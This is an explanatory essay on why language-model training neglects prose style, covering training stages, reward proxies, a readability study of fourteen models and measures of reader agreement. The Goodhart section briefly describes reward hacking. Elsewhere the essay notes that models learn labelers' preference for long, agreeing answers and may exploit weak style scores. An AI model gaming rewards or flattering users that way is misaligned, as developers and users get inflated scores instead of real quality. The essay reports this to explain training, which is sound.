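# Prose Style in Language Model Training: Why It Is Under-Optimised and How Writing Quality Is Measured

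## How language models are trained and where prose style comes in

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them in stages, and each stage adjusts the model according to a numerical measure of its performance. This measure is easy to get for code or arithmetic, because a program can run the code or check the sum. No program can check in the same way whether a page reads well, which partly explains how chatbots write.

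Take the question why bread goes stale. Here is an invented answer in the typical chatbot manner:

> Great question! Bread doesn't just dry out — it undergoes a fascinating transformation. As a loaf cools and ages, its starch gradually crystallizes, leaving the crumb firm, dry, and crumbly. Interestingly, refrigeration actually accelerates this process. The key takeaway? Store your bread at room temperature, or freeze it to lock in that just-baked freshness.

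And a plainer one:

> Bread goes stale because its starch forms crystals as the loaf cools and ages, which makes the crumb firm and dry. This happens faster in the fridge, so bread keeps better at room temperature or in the freezer.

The facts and the advice are the same. The plain version is about a third shorter, and it opens with the cause. The chatbot version spends its extra words on praising the question, correcting a mistake nobody made, announcing that the material is interesting, and asking a question only to answer it. (Some readers will still like it better. It is friendlier.)

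Prose style is a text's word choice, sentence structure, rhythm, tone and voice, as distinct from its content. The two bread answers differ in style but have almost the same content. Writing quality is a reader's overall judgement of how well a text is written, and style is only one part of it. An editor may find every sentence of an essay graceful and still call the essay badly written because its argument is unfocused.

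### Pretraining on human text

Training starts with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the procedure for engineers. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the prediction error. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance and 3.0 if it gave 5%.

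During pretraining, nobody judges the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the page's author wrote next. Style matters only as one more thing to predict. After a paragraph of contract law, the most likely continuation is more contract law in the same stiff phrasing, so the model is trained to match the style of the preceding text, good or bad.

The result, called a base model, can write in many styles, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Tülu and Olmo models, gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also called the RLHF Book. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 adds George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text, including a note on the day of the week on which 2009 began.

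### Fine-tuning on example answers

To train a model to answer requests, developers continue training it on examples, each a request paired with a good reply. They still score the model token by token, but now against the example reply. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model behind the standard recipe of 2022, hired labelers wrote such replies, and Lambert puts the number of examples in that recipe at about 10,000. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert says model-written examples have since largely replaced human-written ones at this stage.

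Training here affects style strongly and directly, because the model learns to write like the examples. If thousands of them begin with "Great question!", the model's answers will too. Training treats any departure from the example as an error, even when the model's phrase is better. If an older chatbot wrote the example replies, the new model picks up that chatbot's mannerisms along with its knowledge.

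### Preference training

In preference training, a model learns from records of which of two responses people, or models standing in for them, preferred. An example reply doesn't provide this comparison. Typically, a labeler reads two answers to the same request and rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then often reduce the rating to a choice of A or B. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so both may be poor.

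People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers usually build a stand-in for them. This takes two more terms. A reward is the number that tells a model during reinforcement learning how good its output was, for instance 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one. A reward model is a model trained on preferences to predict which text readers would prefer; shown the two bread answers, it might return 2.1 for the chatty one and 1.4 for the plain one. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert gives the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

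$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ is the answer from the model $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, its own state before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. With a large $\beta$ the model keeps most of the style it had after fine-tuning. With a small one, whatever the reward model scores highly takes over.

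One variant, direct preference optimisation, which Türkoğlu also covers, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the preferred and rejected answers. Another uses a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. It might note that the chatty bread answer takes two sentences to reach the cause. Developers can also use a model judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to grade or compare texts. For example, they could paste both bread answers into a chatbot and ask which is better written.

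Preference training is the first stage at which anyone compares whole answers, so it is the first at which style can affect the choice. The RLHF Book describes this stage as largely about style. But a labeler usually records one choice per pair, and that choice reflects accuracy, completeness, tone and layout together. Labelers can, and probably should, prefer a clumsy answer with the right facts to a well-written wrong one.

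Lambert prints two of Tülu 3's answers explaining reinforcement learning from human feedback, one from before preference training and one from after. The first is four paragraphs of ordinary, rather flat prose. The second has similar information but adds numbered points, bold labels and lists of applications and challenges. Preference training can evidently change style a great deal without anyone aiming at good prose. This fits Lambert's argument, in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, that style is harder to measure and so less likely to be optimised.

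### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is computed by an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct or software passes a test. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), fine-tuning teaches form, preference training uses a learned judge to teach taste, and verifiable rewards use a program to teach judgement.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail. The model puts its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule can compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler runs the model's code on prepared test cases. The model attempts each question 16 times, and the training procedure scores each attempt against the others by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose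 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for the rest. The correct attempts then score +1.73 and the others −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. A correct solution scores +1.73 whether it is written well or badly.

Training that rewards only correctness does not deliberately shape style, so style can drift. DeepSeek's first model trained this way, R1-Zero, wrote responses that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which is about all of style that a program can easily measure.

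Developers also use reinforcement learning on work that a program cannot check, by having a model judge it instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that reports and presentations have no simple unit test, so Beam's developers had a judge model inspect the finished documents. The recipe in *Thomson* (2026) also includes a separate style reward for research reports. In a single call, a judge model looks at the whole report and considers its use of flowing prose versus bullets, tables and headings.

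The stages now repeat and overlap. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which a developer trains separate specialist models, sometimes ten or more, and then trains one final model to imitate them all.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Apart from the simplest checks, every score in these stages is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what one cares about, as when a teacher judges effort by the number of pages. Proxies are often unavoidable. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of helpfulness. People can establish how helpful a response is only by checking it carefully, so OpenAI trains a model to predict their preferences and optimises that prediction.

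The problem with doing so is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Lambert gives both this observation and the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A sign of quality is useful until people, or training procedures, start producing it for its own sake. For example, good travel writing tends to be full of place names. If a model is rewarded for using place names, it will fill its paragraphs with them, and we can no longer judge the writing by counting them.

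Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it stands for. To limit this risk, DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

Reliability and validity help in deciding how far to trust a proxy. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same text agree. For example, two editors are reliable judges of ten essays if they separately put them in nearly the same order. Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. A word counter is perfectly reliable because it returns the same figure every time, but it has almost no validity as a measure of writing quality. Judges can also be reliable without being valid, since a judge that makes the same mistake every time is still consistent. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data is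 noisy but has little systematic bias, while preference data from models has little noise and more bias.

### A sorting program and a paragraph

A program that sorts numbers is easy to check. A tester can give it 3, 1, 2 and look for 1, 2, 3. A more general test accepts any list and confirms that no item is larger than the next and that the program has not added or lost any items. The check takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. Anyone who repeats it gets the same result, and nobody disputes what the right answer is. A careless tester can miss a case, but another tester can prove the mistake by showing that case.

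Having people judge whether a paragraph is well written is expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 graded outputs per step, or about 5.3 million in total. At Lambert's prices, having a person judge each output once would cost between $5 million and $50 million, while having a model do it would cost less than $53,000. Human judgements also take longer to collect. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the first batches partly wasted while buyer and supplier work out what they want. The judges also need expertise to label writing as good or bad, as Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu point out in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025).

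Paying for more judgements would not supply a right answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Two careful readers can disagree and both give good reasons, and neither has made the kind of mistake that a test exposes in a faulty sorting program. A program could check some features of the poems, such as whether every sentence starts with the letter g, if the request had asked for that, but a dreadful poem could still pass.

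### The evaluator's tasks

To find out whether a new model writes better than the old one, a developer has to choose readers, such as working editors or the product's users, and check how much they agree before relying on their average rating.

In pairwise comparison, a judge says which of two texts is better instead of scoring each one. A reader who cannot decide whether the plain bread answer deserves a 6 or a 7 can often say immediately whether they prefer it to the other answer. The evaluator then combines many such choices into a ranking. If the new model comes out ahead, the evaluator checks that it did not win just because its answers were longer and had more headings.

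A ranking doesn't show why one text lost to another. To find out, the evaluator can score each text separately against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the first sentence answers the question". Because human reading is slow, a model will probably take over much of the judging, and the evaluator must then check its judgments against those of the readers it replaces. The developer may also want to train the language model on the resulting score, in which case the model can learn to exploit any weakness in the earlier steps.

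## Why tasks with checkable answers take priority over style

Developers have good reason to rely on rewards that are harder to cheat, such as software tests, because a model may exploit a weak style score. Nathan Lambert gives several more reasons in his Interconnects essay on AI writing. He draws on his experience of training models and reports no experiment, so these reasons are hypotheses. Some concern measurement and others concern incentives or product choices, so a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

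Besides the difficulty of scoring style, Lambert points to competition between training aims. Preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims, and each added aim leaves less influence for the rest. Training also picks up easier signals, such as labelers' tendency to favour long answers and answers that agree with them. A model can learn to produce both without writing any better. Lambert says many of his colleagues on Olmo prefer models with lower scores on AlpacaEval and LMArena, two public rankings built from preferences between chatbots' answers. If they are right, optimising for those rankings would produce prose that the people building the model like less.

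Good prose often takes longer to read, even for someone interested in the subject, and most ChatGPT users just want the information. Labelers also have a financial reason to hurry, since many earn a fixed amount per item. At a hypothetical $1 per comparison, a labeler who spends two minutes on each earns $30 an hour, but one who spends four minutes, perhaps to appreciate subtler answers, earns $15. Lambert doubts that any provider would give up some maths or coding ability for slightly better prose, because prose is not what earns them money.

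Some of the blandness is a product choice. Developers design a few predictable personalities for an average user, although users disagree about what good writing is. Designing for the average rules out a dry joke that one reader in five loves and the other four find irritating. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive topics and avoid strong opinions, whereas Lambert thinks the best writing states a clear one. That seems right for a newspaper column, but an explanation of why bread goes stale needs no opinion and can still be badly written.

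### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker whose tasks compete for the same time and attention. If the employer can measure one task well and another badly, and pays by results on the first, the worker moves effort to it from the second. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has a reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity or clear expression.

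Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the employer should often pay less for the measurable task than it is worth, and sometimes nothing beyond a fixed wage. Take a simple case in which risk doesn't matter, nobody can measure the second task at all, and the worker does some of it anyway out of interest or pride. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is then

$$b = v_1 - d\,v_2$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values of a unit of measured and unmeasured work, and $d$ is how much unmeasured work the employer loses for each extra unit of measured work. If a measured unit is worth $10 and displaces half a unit of other work worth $8 a unit, the best bonus is $6. For a language model, the equivalent would be to weaken the coding reward for the sake of the prose, and Lambert doubts that anyone will.

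The comparison isn't exact, because a model has no wage and doesn't get tired. The limited resources are the developer's staff and computing time, and the influence each reward has on the model's weights. But an unreliable score can limit improvement in style even when tasks don't compete for effort, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

A model writes four drafts of an answer, and the developer keeps the one with the highest total score. Each draft has a correctness $C$ and a style $S$. They vary independently and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. An automatic check measures $C$ exactly. The style score is $S$ plus a random error $N$ with variance 3, so style accounts for only a quarter of the score's variance, and its reliability is 1/4. The total is

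$$T = C + w(S + N)$$

where $w$ is the weight the developer gives to the style score. The variance of $T$ is $1 + w^2(1+3) = 1 + 4w^2$.

On average, the best of four draws from a normal distribution lies 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. To find how much of that advantage is correctness, divide the covariance of $C$ and $T$, which is 1, by the standard deviation of $T$. For style the covariance is $w$. The expected gains over a random draft are therefore

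$$\text{gain in } C = \frac{1.03}{\sqrt{1+4w^2}}, \qquad \text{gain in } S = \frac{1.03\,w}{\sqrt{1+4w^2}}$$

A developer who values correctness and style equally wants to maximise the sum of their gains, $1.03(1+w)/\sqrt{1+4w^2}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $1 + 4w^2 = 4w(1+w)$, so $w = 1/4$. The square root is then about 1.118, so the gains are 0.92 in correctness and 0.23 in style.

| Weight on the style score | Gain in correctness | Gain in style | Total |
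|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, the developer does worse than by ignoring style, because errors in the style score so often lead the developer to pick the wrong draft. So even for someone who cares equally about both, the best policy improves correctness four times as much as style. An outsider who saw only the results might conclude that the developer didn't care about style.

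Better measurement changes the answer. If the developer averages four independent style scores, the error variance falls to 3/4, the best weight rises to 4/7, and the gains become 0.82 and 0.47. Style gains twice as much for a small loss of correctness. (This works only for random error. If all four judges favour long drafts, their average will too.)

### Harm, neglect and weak demand

Many users complain that models' style has got worse, whereas an unreliable score explains only why it might improve slowly. Jared Friedman makes this complaint in the winter 2027 edition of *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas that the investment firm Y Combinator would like to fund. He writes that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025, and that the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style".

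This is an investor's claim, and Friedman gives no measurements or examples to support it. He is inviting founders to apply for money to fill a gap, which is more attractive if the big labs can't close it. The newsletter writer Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, quotes the request in full and separately cites a comparison by Parse, which studies chatbots' answers. Parse gave four ChatGPT models the same 1,500 prompts and found that newer models used "I'd" far more often. This shows that style changes between versions, but a count of one word can't establish whether the prose got worse or which reward was responsible.

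Friedman claims that training for code itself makes prose worse, even if the developer works as hard on style as before. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one gets the coding reward, and asking readers to compare their prose without knowing which is which.

If neglect explains the poor prose, the coding reward itself does no damage. The developer puts staff and computing time into code and leaves the faults in the prose uncorrected, and a determined effort would fix them without hurting the code. If the explanation is weak demand, the developer could improve the prose but doesn't expect customers to pay for it.

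These explanations can all be true at once, and people often conflate them. Within a few sentences, Friedman blames the rewards and then adds that the major labs would always choose coding over style if they had to, which is a reason for them to neglect style. He then describes an opportunity for a startup, which assumes that demand exists.

### Hard-to-read phrasing in fourteen models

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, October 2026) provides evidence on whether training for maths, code and reasoning directly harms prose. The three linguists suspected that this training pushes models to pack more information into fewer words, making their text harder to read. They first checked whether text written by models is in fact harder to read.

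They collected text from 14 models. Nine were large and recent: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models at different stages of training, namely the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the base, Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B. (Olmo Think writes out its reasoning before answering.)

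Twelve of the models discussed ten everyday topics, such as whether to learn the guitar at 40, with another model that played the user for up to 12 turns. The nine large models also looked for bugs in five real software projects and answered questions about what they had found. All 14 models wrote 70 essays each on school assignments, for comparison with 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students.

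Clark and colleagues then counted features that earlier reading research had linked to difficulty. The examples here all come from the models' own replies:

| Feature | Example | Why it can slow a reader down |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "verified red against the original" | Unpredictable words take longer to process |
| Long gaps between related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to hold "cat" in memory until "is" |
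| Relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, with nothing to mark the start of the clause |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader may take the word for a noun at first |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The literal meaning doesn't fit, so the reader has to find another |

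All nine large models used more rare word pairs than people did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally describe living things. Most also left longer gaps between related words, stacked more nouns and, in conversation, used more relative clauses without "that". For the first two measures, the comparison with people rests mainly on the student essays, whose writers were roughly 11 to 18 years old and may well have used safer word combinations than a good adult essayist would.

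Another problem is that a model may use a rare phrase only because its subject is unusual. To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. In an invented example, a model writes "The cache bites on restart" and the sentence comes back as "The cache causes problems when it restarts." The content is the same, so the model could have used the plainer wording.

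After the round trip, text from almost all the large models had fewer rare word pairs, whether it came from conversations, coding sessions or essays. For the most part, it also had fewer nouns used as verbs and fewer lifeless subjects paired with verbs for living things. Relative clauses without "that" became less common and those with "that" more common, so the models seem to have been leaving out the optional "that". Stacked nouns and long gaps became less common in conversation and coding but hardly changed in the essays. The effects were generally smaller in the essays, and Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression.

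Translation programs favour common phrasing, so the round trip would probably make almost anyone's prose a little plainer. But the text of the two Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little or not at all on the word-pair measures, so translation alone can't explain the large changes in other models' text. Within the Olmo family, the change was larger for Instruct than for the base model, and larger still for Think, whose text changed as much as that of the large commercial models.

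This fits the idea that later training causes the trouble, but we can't attribute it specifically to a reward for code or maths, because the three Olmo models also differ in their training examples. The features are also only a proxy for difficulty, because Clark and colleagues inferred difficulty from earlier research and did not time people reading these texts. Good writers also use nouns as verbs, and the cat sentence in the table is pleasant. The study covers only English and a few topics and software projects.

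Friedman's word "flatten" also doesn't fit these results well. Flat prose is predictable, whereas these models combined words in unusually unpredictable ways. Readers might well call both kinds of prose robotic, but developers would have to correct them differently.

### A small model under a length penalty

Clark and colleagues next tried to produce the compression themselves. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It had to turn a short structured description of an event into one English sentence, and several sentences could be right. Given a man, his wife and a gift, for instance, the model could write that he "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife", which is one token longer.

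The reward for a sentence $y$ was

$$R = c\,f - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $f$ is 1 or 0 for the right format, $|y|$ is the length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each token. With $\lambda = 0.03$, a correct sentence of 10 tokens earns 0.70 and a correct one of 11 tokens earns 0.67. The model received no instruction to be brief. It wrote 16 sentences for each event, and training compared their rewards within the group, much as DeepSeek's did.

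The researchers tested four values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1, each with and without a KL penalty, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. They repeated every setting with three random seeds, making 24 runs. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of tokens it saves. With $\beta = 0.04$ and one token saved, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 would raise the shorter wording's share from 50% to 56%, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would raise it to 92%. Without the KL penalty, the formula sets no limit on this preference, which can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

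The runs behaved much like this. With the KL penalty, the preference for the shorter wording rose gradually as $\lambda$ increased. Without it, any length penalty above zero made the models from all three seeds choose the shorter wording almost every time. The models left out the optional "that" in more than 98% of the sentences of the kinds they had trained on. People include or omit it depending on the context, and are more likely to include it when what follows is hard to predict.

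The models also began dropping "that" from constructions the training had not covered, such as "was sure that the door was locked", but the effect did not extend much further. Clark and colleagues tested four constructions that had nothing to do with "that". Only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. The choices between active and passive and between "to" and "in order to" did not change under the length penalty. In the fourth, "all the cookies" against "all of the cookies", the starting model already preferred the short form so strongly that there was little room for change.

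So a reward with no term for grammar can change a model's grammar, at least in a small model on an artificial task. But the change came from a length penalty, and the experiment didn't involve training a model to write code. The runs without a length penalty are closer to an ordinary verifiable reward. When those runs also had no KL penalty, the share of short sentences ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Rewarding correctness alone seems to have let the style vary in no consistent direction. On this evidence, Friedman's "actively" is too strong unless something else in commercial models' training rewards brevity.

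Developers might penalise length because long outputs cost money and use up the limited amount of text that a model can take into account. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. OpenAI could have achieved that in many ways, so the claim doesn't establish that it used a length penalty.

OpenAI has told developers that, on long tasks, the model may carry abbreviations, jargon and shorthand from its reasoning, or from other AI agents, into the final answer (Search Engine Journal, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). Notes that help a model finish a task can evidently end up in text meant for people. OpenAI suggests telling the model to write for someone who has not followed the work. If that is enough, the model can still write plainly, and training has changed its habits more than its ability.

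Developers can also reverse the trend from one model to the next. Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with its successor, Opus 5.5, across different features and kinds of text. Opus 5.5 scored lower for difficulty in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Anthropic does not appear to have sacrificed coding ability to achieve this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a collection of user reactions from November 2026, the blogger thezvi quotes one user who keeps Opus 5.5 as "a coding workhorse".

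### GPT-5.2 and the models that followed

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a plainer case of neglect, because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it that way. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, he took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his reply: "I think we just screwed that up." Altman said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it had limited bandwidth and sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

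OpenAI had shown more interest in prose in early 2025. In February it promoted GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, whereas its announcement of GPT-5.2 concentrated on spreadsheets, presentations and code. In March, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*, Altman posted a 1,172-word story about AI and grief written by an unreleased model. The novelist Jeanette Winterson called it "beautiful and moving", but Kyle Barr of Gizmodo thought the model's writing "still sucks".

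Altman was answering a complaint in public, and limited bandwidth is easier to admit than a training method that damages prose. Still, later models provide a check on his account. If neglect was the problem, renewed effort should have improved their writing without making their code worse.

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". It reported a 26.8% reduction in invented facts on questions in fields such as medicine and law when the model could search the web. To show that the writing had improved, it printed two poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last round and gave its own opinion that the new one was better. The new poem ends with a mailbox emoji, but it does have more visual detail, including a stoop with a chipped blue rail, where the old one had "the tenderness of leaving".

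GPT-5.4 followed the same month. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, the blogger thezvi collected early reactions, in which many users thought its writing and personality were much improved. Some now used it for writing and editing, where earlier models had been no help. He also judged it clearly good at coding. These impressions come from people who chose to comment, but they fit Altman's account better than the idea that coding rewards unavoidably harm writing.

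OpenAI kept working on readability. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that in technical and coding conversations, the September models gave slightly shorter answers with less jargon and fewer unusual turns of phrase, while keeping the substance. Clark and colleagues had counted much the same faults in GPT-5.6, and they expected the pressure towards compression to be strongest in that setting.

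Users disagreed about the writing of GPT-6.2 Astra when it came out in November. Every, a company whose team of about 30 tests new models on its own work, called it "a real step back for writing". Another user quoted by thezvi rated it "much stronger at writing clearly" than the leading Claude models. They may have been judging different things, since an editor who wants a lively draft and a programmer who wants a clear explanation can both be right about the same model. Ten months after the town hall, Altman again acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do, this time on making its models "nice to work with", and said that upcoming releases would prioritise it.

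### Who pays for good prose

When a company neglects something for that long, it has probably decided that other things matter more to its customers. Lambert believes writing is not a lucrative market, and he gives GPT-4.5 as an example. By his account, it wrote slightly better prose, but OpenAI withdrew it almost immediately after launch because it was slow and uneconomic. However, GPT-4.5 was expensive to run whatever people used it for, so we can't tell from its withdrawal what they would have paid for the same prose from a cheaper model.

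The money in coding is easier to see. According to Help Net Security, the median OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 worth of tokens a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest users exceed $7,000. OpenAI gave these figures to illustrate the growth of its coding agents, which carry out long software tasks on their own. An ordinary ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month. OpenAI's researchers aren't paying customers, but their heavy use gives the company reason to expect similar use elsewhere.

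Lambert also expects that humans will never read most of the text that agents write. He criticises AI prose, but he would not want literary writing for most of his own uses of AI because it would slow him down. This argument is about literary prose, though, and people who use models for code also need to understand what the model has done. The September changes to jargon and odd phrasing were for those users. Weak demand may explain why models don't write like novelists, but it doesn't explain well why a programmer has to reread a bug report to understand it.

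A company can make different choices for different customers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (6 August 2026) announced a version of the model for everyday conversation, with more focused answers and less unnecessary formatting. OpenAI did not change the version in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding product. A billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even a small improvement in its writing may be worth the effort. Separate versions also let a developer improve the prose in one product without risking worse code in another.

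Lambert thinks the Chinese company Moonshot AI must have put careful work into its Kimi K2 models, since people praise their creative writing. But Kimi K2.5 was one of the nine large models in which Clark and colleagues found too many rare word pairs, so a model that is good at creative writing isn't necessarily easy to read. Lambert expects that someone will eventually build a model just for writing. This would require redoing all the training after pretraining, which he considers expensive but affordable. Even then, he doesn't expect the model to match the best human writers within a few years.

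Such a model would be a useful test, particularly if its developer also published its coding results. If it wrote good prose but much worse code, that would support Friedman's claim that the two conflict. If it did both well and few people paid for it, weak demand would be the better explanation.

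## Choosing readers and finding out how far they agree

An evaluator has to decide whose opinions count before collecting any judgements. This choice can change the result because educated people often disagree about the same piece of writing.

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) measured how far readers agree. The researchers worked for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that produces admissions tests. They gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 distinguished readers, who were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers sorted the papers into nine piles by merit. The researchers gave them no criteria because they wanted to see how people grade when left to themselves.

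Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. These figures overstate the disagreement a little, since with 53 readers a single eccentric can add a grade. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better guide. A correlation of 1 would mean that two readers' grades rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated. If grades roughly follow a normal distribution, 0.31 means that two readers put a random pair of papers in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

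Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few tendencies underlying many correlations, to find readers who graded alike. They found a substantial core of agreement about merit and five "schools of thought". According to *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014), the schools corresponded to ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. A reader who cares most about ideas, for example, might forgive bad spelling in an original paper. But more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from preferences unique to one reader.

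The number five probably depends on who was reading. In an earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement, along with three weak groups of readers that they thought might be due to chance. Later scholars criticised the 1961 study for reducing the judgement of writing to a handful of factors. Haswell, once one of these critics, now defends the scoring scale that Diederich based on the study. He sees it as a shared vocabulary meant to help teachers discuss their differences.

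In the study, readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so the teachers' taste seems to have been the closest to a common one. English teachers may therefore be a good choice for an evaluator who can afford only one kind of reader.

### Agreement beyond chance

When readers accept or reject texts, or choose between two, evaluators often report how often their verdicts match. The percentage can look impressive even when the readers have little in common. Suppose two editors each read the same 100 paragraphs and decide which are fit to print:

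| | Editor B prints | Editor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A prints | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Editor A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 paragraphs. But each editor prints 80% of what they read, so two editors who chose at random in those proportions would both print 64 paragraphs and both reject 4. They would agree on 68 without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real editors get from chance towards perfect agreement:

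$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below it. If each editor had printed 50 paragraphs and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

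Correcting for chance agreement matters when reading published results. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared stories from two models, and any two of them agreed on between 76.8% and 84.8% of their choices. Kappa would be about 0.54 to 0.70 if their choices were evenly split between the models, and lower if they mostly preferred the same one.

### Averaging several readers

A single reader's grade is a poor guide if two readers correlate at only 0.3, but the average of several grades can be a good one. Think of each grade as a verdict that all readers share plus an error of the reader's own. If two readers correlate at $r$, the shared verdict accounts for a fraction $r$ of the variance in their grades, and the errors account for $1-r$. Averaging $k$ readers leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the errors by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

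$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With $r = 0.3$, the average grade from five readers has a reliability of about 0.68, rising to 0.81 with ten readers and 0.90 with twenty. The first few extra readers improve reliability most. Despite their disagreements, the 53 readers of 1961 would have reached 0.96, so another 53 people from the same fields would have produced nearly the same average grades.

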